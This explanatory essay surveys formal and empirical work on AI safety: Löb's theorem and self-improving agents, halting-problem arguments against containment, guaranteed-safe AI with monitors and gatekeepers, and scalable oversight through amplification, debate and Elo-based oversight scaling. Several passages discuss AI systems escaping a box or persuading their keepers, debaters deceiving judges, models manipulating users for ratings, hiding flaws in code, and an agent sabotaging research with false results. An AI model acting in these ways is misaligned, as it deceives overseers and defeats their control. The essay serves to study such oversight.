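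The agent can read the successor's code and show that the successor will take either the fallback or an action that T proves is at least as good as the fallback. The agent must then infer from the existence of such a proof that the action is in fact at least as good. It can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs a general principle: for every statement φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true.

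A consistent T can't prove this principle. When φ is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this implies that T never proves "0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The agent might try to manage with less. It doesn't care about "0 = 1", so perhaps it could keep the principle for useful statements, such as those comparing two actions. Martin Löb ruled this out in 1955. He proved that T can derive "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. The reasoning is short:

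1. Suppose T derives "if T proves φ, then φ". Add "not φ" to T as an extra axiom.
2. The enlarged theory can conclude that T does not prove φ.
3. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" leads to no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

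To vouch for its successor's actions, the agent would thus need to prove beforehand that each of them is good, and the Vingean principle rules this out. Designers could add the general principle to T as an axiom, but then T would be inconsistent and would prove everything, including that the fallback is the worst possible action, so the checker would pass any plan.

The agent can safely trust a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory consist of the one before it plus the axiom that everything the earlier theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones this. An agent that began with the millionth theory and rewrote itself once a second would run out of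 weaker theories in less than 12 days.

The Löbian obstacle applies only to AI systems that require this kind of proof before improving themselves, so it does not rule out self-improvement in general. It makes those systems reject even obviously safe improvements. Such a system would do little harm, but it would fall behind systems whose makers accepted weaker evidence.

### The agent that never presses the button

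Giving the agent more trust in its successors can create the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have proved that it will press it later. It concludes that it will reach its goal either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

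This *procrastination paradox* depends on the agent's complete trust in its later self. An agent that uses ZFC has no such trust, so it presses the button at once. Any remedy for the Löbian obstacle must therefore allow enough trust for safe rewrites without allowing endless delay. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities instead of proofs, but Fallenstein later found that their system had almost the same paradox.

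Fallenstein found a partial remedy, an endless series of theories in which each can trust the next, so the agent never runs out of successors it may approve. The trust extends only to claims that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check each moment separately. One such claim is that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. The claim that the agent will eventually press the button is not of this type, since no finite period of waiting could disprove it. This limitation is useful for control, because people mostly want to know that certain things will never happen. But someone still has to describe mathematically how the world works and what would count as destroying it.

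Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of this theory, a rule for inferring that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, in HOL4, a program that helps people construct and check mathematical proofs.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, 0.1 is a reasonable probability that the digit is 7. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet and requires that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a system meeting this condition learns, in the long run, to trust its own future probabilities.

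*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes problems that logical induction leaves unsolved. The system's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to do enough computation, and an agent may have to act on them. Logical induction also lacks a satisfactory rule for turning beliefs into decisions.

Demski and his colleagues also sketch proofs about agents that maximise expected utility. They say one agent trusts another if it would not modify the other when it had the chance. In their main theorem, an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, even though it doesn't know which actions its later self will take. The theorem depends on severe assumptions. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one situation, and it may not force further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its best later action will be, or overestimate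 it, before it knows which action that is. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

Even a more realistic theorem would show only that an agent has no motive to change the properties it already has. If its makers had given it a slightly wrong goal, the theorem would imply that it kept that goal.

It is unclear how much these results apply to current AI. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of notes, points out that a language model is not a logical theory, so Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to one. Fallenstein and Soares expected similar problems to appear in other frameworks, and the paradox in Christiano's probabilistic system gives this expectation some support. But no developer makes a language model prove that its successor is safe. AI companies judge new models mainly by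 tests and do not require a guarantee, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle.

### Why no checker can judge every program

People could also try to prove that a system is safe before they switch it on. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in a journal in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can do this.

If a checker could correctly determine whether running any given program would harm people, it could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computation will ever finish. For any harmless computation, someone could write a program that runs it and, if it finishes, opens the floodgates of a dam. That program would do harm exactly when the computation finishes, so checking it for harm would show whether the computation finishes.

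In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. If one existed, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite, so the prediction would always be wrong. It is also impossible to write a program that determines whether any given program will cause harm.

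The computation might, for example, search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. To decide whether the floodgates will open, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Alfonseca and his colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require people to simulate what it was going to do, and that this is impossible in both theory and practice.

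The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. The program that opens the floodgates isn't intelligent, and the same theorem applied to the computers of the 1950s. The theorem also assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle a checker could find out which. This isn't much help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

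### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combined results of this kind with arguments from many other fields in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He concluded that people can't fully control an advanced AI.

Yampolskiy distinguishes several kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. An aligned car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest area. Under delegated control, the car decides where the passenger would benefit from stopping without being told to stop. The car becomes more helpful as the passenger gives up more control, and Yampolskiy thinks that no arrangement combines full safety with full human control.

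He also shows that no system can obey every possible order. An AI told to disobey can't comply, because complying would itself be obedience. But a human soldier couldn't obey that order either, and armies still function. To keep control of an AI, people need it to obey only a much smaller set of orders, starting with the order to stop.

The car example is more persuasive because it describes a drawback that real designers face, but it does not show that every compromise is dangerous. If a car usually chooses where to stop but also has an emergency brake, its passengers give up some control and keep the most important part. Yampolskiy's most practical argument is that those who want to build a superintelligence should first have to show that people can control it, which nobody has done.

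### Building only what people can check

The usual reply to Alfonseca and his colleagues is that nobody needs to judge every program. Engineers have no method for deciding whether an arbitrary steel structure would hold up a road, so they build only designs whose strength they can calculate. Programmers can likewise use a checker that labels each program either "safe" or "not shown to be safe", and reject everything in the second group. The halting problem does not rule out such a checker, because the checker is allowed to reject harmless programs. The program with the floodgates also becomes easy to judge if its author limits the search to a million steps, because the checker can then run it.

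The people checking a design can be less able than its designer. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in a minute. Similarly, a superintelligence could submit a program with a proof that the program is safe, and a small, simple checker could verify the proof regardless of how the superintelligence found it. Fallenstein and Soares's agent divides the work in the same way.

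Programmers have verified some important software in this way. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Its makers proved that its code meets a precise specification. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks.

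Learned networks are harder to check because training produces a huge number of connected calculations that nobody designed to be easy to verify. The halting problem is not the obstacle, since a language model's arithmetic for each word always finishes.

A quick method of checking a network can reject one that is safe. Consider a tiny network that takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron calculates x − y and the other calculates y − x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two. Suppose the safety rule is that the output must never exceed 1.5. The quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the method puts the highest possible sum at 2 and rejects the network. But only one neuron can be above 0 at a time, so the true maximum is 1 and the network is safe.

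An exact method considers two cases separately, one where x is larger and one where y is larger. Each additional neuron like this can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of the cases and verified several properties of networks trained to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 such neurons. Large language models have millions of neurons. Their designers also have no rule to check that is as simple as "the output must not exceed 1.5", because nobody has a formula that separates honest advice from manipulation.

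The reply to Alfonseca is therefore logically sound, but it does not provide a way to verify the systems that companies build. A more promising option is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of the components around it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Omohundro, combines several research efforts of this kind into one programme. Each needs three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are uncertain about. The *safety specification* states in the same mathematical language which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and his colleagues want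 developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems to have to provide such guarantees, as operators of critical infrastructure already have to meet high safety standards.

Suppose a learned network controls the valve that fills a town's water tank. In the world model, the valve can raise the water level by up to 0.3 metres a minute, and the town's use lowers it by between 0 and 0.2 metres a minute. The specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. Nobody knows how the network chooses its settings, so the engineers add a monitor and a backup. The monitor adds the rise that the network requests to the current level. If the total is no more than 10 metres, the monitor allows the request. Otherwise, the backup closes the valve for that minute.

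At 9.8 metres, for example, a request for 0.1 goes through, because the level can't then exceed 9.9. A request for 0.3 might bring it to 10.1, so the valve closes. The proof has two cases. If the level is at most 10 now and the request goes through, the monitor has already checked that the level will be at most 10 in the next minute. If the valve closes, the level can't rise. A tank that starts below the limit therefore never exceeds it.

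The guarantee can allow for unreliable equipment. If the valve has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of sticking open in any minute, the chance that it sticks open at some point in a year (525,600 minutes) is at most about 0.05%.

This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would also hold for a superintelligence that could affect the world only by requesting a valve setting. But a superintelligence this restricted would have very little use, and the proof becomes harder with each additional action the system is allowed to take.

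### Where the proof meets the world

The tank can still overflow. If the engineers forgot about rain, a storm could push the level above 10 metres with the valve closed. The specification is also incomplete, because a network that never opened the valve would satisfy it while the town ran out of water.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an early research agenda on which Tallinn gave feedback, distinguishes *verification* ("Did I build the system right?") from *validity* ("Did I build the right system?"), a distinction that fits these two failures. The survey adds that ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its designers know, whereas many AI systems act in environments their designers know only in part. For such systems, it may be practical to prove only that they act correctly given what they know.

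Even computers can behave differently from their designers' models. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secret data even if the software had no bugs. A proof that assumed an ideal processor would not have revealed them. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, argued in a 2024 essay that the gap between model and reality is much wider for living things and societies, because nobody has complete models of them or enough data about their present state.

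Harm is harder to define than an overflowing tank. A vaccine may save thousands of people and injure a few. An AI adviser might win an election for its client with messages that are each lawful and true. The specification could limit how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are harmful and whether doing nothing is the right comparison. Supporters can fairly answer that a specification need not contain everything people value, and that reliably ruling out a short list of disasters would help a great deal. That answer is good for a machine with a narrow job but weaker for a superintelligence, which has many ways to act and could cause a disaster that nobody had listed.

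### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, who wanted to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, while meeting mathematical safety guarantees. He hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do.

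Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme from the start and has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, revised the plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI models into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are to run to their scheduled end.

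ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the world model mostly describes computers, and people can specify more of what they want. It is funding eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Verified software could close some of the gaps through which an AI system might escape from a box, but it would not stop the system from persuading its keeper to let it out.

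The new plan also relies on AI to do most of the work. Writing proofs used to take people so long that they could verify only fairly small programs, and Ammann expects AI agents to remove this limit. A checker can catch an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but not a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions with particular care. Ammann wants tools that help them by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme ends in late 2027, and she lists as an open question whether it should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

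## 2018 to 2026: judging work that people cannot check themselves

A proof can show that a system works correctly only if somebody has stated mathematically what the system should do. Nobody knows how to do that for a legal strategy, a research paper or advice on economic policy. Developers usually train models for such work with RLHF, which rewards answers that look right to a judge. A model that is more capable than its judge can therefore earn high rewards for work containing mistakes that the judge won't notice.

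*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or take in enough of it to tell whether a machine is doing it well. People could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grows, but a model would learn very slowly that way. If developers instead reward a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, a capable model might raise its ratings by manipulating the users.

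*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that weaker judges use to supervise work they could not check unaided. Groups at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed the best-known methods in 2018, all of which use AI systems to help the judge.

### Dividing a novel among assistants

Suppose an editor has to decide whether the plot of a 600-page novel is consistent, but has time to read only a page or two. Christiano and his colleagues proposed a method called *iterated amplification*, in which she divides the question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines their answers. She might ask for a summary of each of the 30 chapters and then look for contradictions among the summaries.

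At first the model is untrained, and the editor can answer only small questions, such as what happens on a single page. The model learns to imitate her answers. She can then summarise a chapter by asking copies of the model about each page and combining their answers, and the model learns to summarise a whole chapter by itself. With copies that can summarise chapters, she can judge the novel's plot, and the model learns to do that too. At every stage the editor and several copies working together are slightly more capable than one copy alone, so the model always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, it ends up approximating the verdict of a very large team of editors, though no editor ever judged the whole novel unaided.

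Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a table matched each number from 1 to 64 with another number in that range, and the model had to work out where a number would end up after as many as 64 uses of the table. This question is easy to split, since 64 uses are 32 uses followed by 32 more. The model learned the tasks at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples of correct answers. But a program written for the purpose split the questions, so the experiment does not show whether people could split up a real task.

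*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains a related method, *recursive reward modelling*, with the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. An editor can't read every draft, so she first trains AI assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and she can judge the results directly. She then uses the assistants' reports to score the agent's drafts, and trains the agent on those scores. Agents trained in this way can help people judge even harder tasks.

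This assumes that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. The assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as the question was to answer, though Leike and his colleagues think that asking for an explanation usually fixes this. The editor must also remember every aspect that matters. If no assistant checks whether the writer copied its ending from another book, the writer may learn to copy.

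Leike and colleagues left open whether errors build up from one level to the next. If each level had an independent 5% chance of introducing an error, and no errors were corrected, all ten levels in a chain would be free of error only about 60% of the time. They suggested training some agents to look for the mistakes of others, and OpenAI's researchers had already centred their own proposal on a contest of this kind.

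### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. A single network can play both sides, as in programs that teach themselves Go, which keeps the two sides equally strong. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

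In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of dispute until one side has no answer, so the judge doesn't hear about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good reply to Alaska.

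The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar faces an equally able opponent who earns a reward for exposing the lie, so if the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

Irving and his colleagues did not assume that the claim was true of people. Judges may cling to what they already believe, whatever the debaters say. They may also have to rule on a step in a proof that uses words they have never seen. Irving and his colleagues admitted, too, that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds rather like training it to deceive. The design's only safeguard against this is the opposing debater.

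The paper reports one small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player in 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. In every version the players could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, whereas a debater who argues in words can invent evidence.

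### An error among 1,024 entries

A debate can be short even when the argument behind it is long. Suppose an accountant's ledger starts at zero and has 1,024 entries. Alice says the final balance is £58,000 and Bob says it is £48,000. Bob is right, because Alice recorded entry 700 as £10,000 more than it was. The manager has no time to add up the ledger, so he asks both for the balance at the middle of the disputed stretch. If they agree on it, the error comes after that point, and if they disagree, the error comes at or before it.

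| Question | Balance after entry | Do they agree? | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

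After ten questions, Alice and Bob agree on the balance after entry 699 but disagree on it after entry 700. The manager looks up one receipt and does one addition. Checking a single entry at random would have given him a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

Alice can't hide a false total by lying about the balances in between, because a false total requires a false step in at least one half. Bob can't win by disputing a correct ledger either, because the questions would lead him to an entry that Alice recorded correctly. Doubling the ledger adds only one question, so 20 questions are enough for about a million entries.

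Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers and for simulations that follow fixed rules. It fails when each step of a simulation involves chance, because a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To find out how far this might go, Irving and his colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical calculation.

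A judge of this kind working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies an answer and evidence that the judge can check, the judge can answer the questions in a larger class called NP. One such question is whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Such a trip may be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it.

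Debate adds an opponent, Bob. If each side makes one statement, the answer is yes when Alice can make a statement x that leads the judge to rule for her whatever statement y Bob makes in reply. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, which allows harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is how to play Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited. An amateur who can't tell whether a champion's opening move was the best one can still watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

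By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in the debate gives the right answer. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Amplification reaches the same class in theory, because a person can keep splitting a question into smaller ones. In practice, basic amplification relies on a person, or a model that imitates one, to think of the decisive subquestion, whereas in a debate the opponent is rewarded for finding it. That makes debate more attractive for a system far more capable than its judge.

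The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and his colleagues offered it as an analogy, not a forecast. The assumption matters because Bob could point to the faulty half of the ledger only if he knew the correct balance at every point.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mainly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

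The clearest example is from arithmetic. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes chosen at random, no known method will find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong because he has run the quick test, but he can't tell which range contains a factor without finding one. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

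The judge can't reject every argument of this type, because honest arguments can also be long. A dishonest Bob could claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but that he isn't sure where. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks one step at random will find that step correct 99.9% of the time. Every step of a sound argument is correct, so the judge would have to check many steps to tell the two apart.

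In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. This works, but it loses much of debate's appeal, because the manager wanted to avoid a complete account of all 1,024 entries.

### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

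In the last round, if Alice says Bob's probability p is too low, she scores 1 − p when the claim is true and −p when it is false. If she says it is too high, the signs are reversed. Suppose her argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each part a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average score is 0, as it is if she says 0.9 is too high. Bob can also state that exactly one part is false, and so reject her conclusion without knowing which part it is.

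An honest Alice who knows that all ten parts are true does better. If Bob gives each a probability of 0.9, she can pick any one, say that his estimate is too low and gain 0.1 every time. The possible rewards grow as a debate goes through more rounds, so she eventually recovers whatever she lost while Bob was giving false estimates. A code reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it does something similar when he withholds approval until the programmer has supplied enough tests.

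The guarantee holds only if the person's verdict in the last round is right and the honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, and the protocol works best when ρ is small.

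For example, suppose eight of twelve studies found that a drug works. Two of those eight, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ = 4. In a chain of twelve deductions, a single error invalidates the conclusion, so ρ = 12. The smallest reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, the number of times the prover has to divide a claim. If d is 3, this is 1/256 for the drug and about 1/20,700 for the chain. Training has to detect this reward amid noise, so it would need many more debates to learn from the chain.

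Bob may defeat a correct argument if it is unstable. He can still defeat false arguments, so the protocol fails by rejecting good work, which is safer than accepting bad work. But the need for stability excludes much of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

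The theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. It concerns the average over many questions and guarantees nothing about any single one. Bob may need far more computation than Alice. The bound grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so she has to divide her claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the right answers. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The original version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and repaired in a corrected text dated July 2026.

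### Trials with people and language models

Experiments are needed to show whether real judges do better after hearing a debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about a story and found that debates of one or two turns did not make their answers more accurate.

Longer debates did help judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read, and let the judge ask questions. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. About half of the errors in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful adviser would presumably be better at obscuring it.

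Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each model defended one of two answers to a question about a story. Weaker models that judged the debates were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those that had seen neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This supports the central claim of 2018, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

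However, some of the improvement must have come simply from hearing quotations from the story. A superintelligence, by contrast, would reason better than its judge even if both had read the same documents. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of advantage, adding questions about mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But debate clearly beat a judge answering without help only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, that comparison gave mixed results.

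The comparison with consultancy is still useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to believe the answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Most people who use AI systems therefore rely on the arrangement that did worse in these trials.

Developers would want to use debate in training as well as to check finished answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges, who were also language models, became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy, had no such benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model graded a stronger model's answers, either from the answer alone or after a consultancy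 or debate. The researchers concluded that debate can produce better grades for training.

Other recent trials are less encouraging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The result with the weakest judge counts against debate, which is meant to help judges much weaker than the debaters. But the figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a consensus offers little protection if both advisers want to mislead the judge.

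The largest recent study of human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with five experiments on 507 people and more than 40 on language models. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs, since a judge who already knows the answer will be right whatever the debaters say. Debate helped people correct their mistakes. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% in one condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%.

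Neither result is strong evidence on its own. The decline has a p-value of 0.068, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the improvement only just meets it at 0.044. If debate made no difference, about two in 40 experiments would meet the threshold by chance. The contrast between people and models is more important, because developers can't afford human judges for millions of debates and plan to use models instead. A method that works with people might therefore stop working when models replace the human judges.

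### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

All these trials used a particular judge and particular debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how the chance of success changes as the gap in ability between them grows. They treated oversight as a contest and used the Elo system, which rates chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of games.

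Engels and his colleagues had language models play four games: debate, a war game, Backdoor Code and Mafia. In Backdoor Code, one side hides a flaw in a program and the other tries to detect it. In their version of Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a single enemy among them. Each night the enemy eliminates a player, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to expel somebody. Models with higher general ratings played both Mafia roles better, but the villagers gained more from extra ability than the enemy did, so intelligence seems to have helped more with detecting lies than with telling them, at least in this game.

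The researchers then used the ratings to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but all of them must succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. It then has an even chance against a system rated 400 points above it. Adding one intermediate overseer splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, adding steps would only lower the chance of success.

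Engels and his colleagues calculated that oversight of a system 400 points above the first overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fall further as the gap widens. Even in debate, oversight would fail almost half the time. A company might tolerate that if it could catch the system at the next attempt, but not if a single failure let the system escape for good.

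The Mafia results come from only one arrangement, five villagers against one enemy, and Engels and his colleagues warn that other arrangements might change them. Each game has a definite winner, but an overseer in real life may never find out that it has lost. The models had to play whenever the researchers asked, so they could not wait for a good opportunity, as Bostrom expected a real system to do. The calculation for stronger systems assumes that the trends continue beyond the models tested so far.

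### What Irving now expects of these methods

Irving later worked at Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In its summary of the work on prover-estimator debate, the institute describes a contest between two AI systems as a promising way to strengthen human judgement, which is a weaker claim than saying that it makes a system safe.

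In 2025 Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues at the institute set out what else would be necessary. They sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example was an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay honest while it works, and that its job can tolerate some errors. Because of the last claim, the argument does not cover decisions in which one error would be a catastrophe. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill". They mention systematic errors by the human judges and the possibility that debaters hide information inside the smaller claims.

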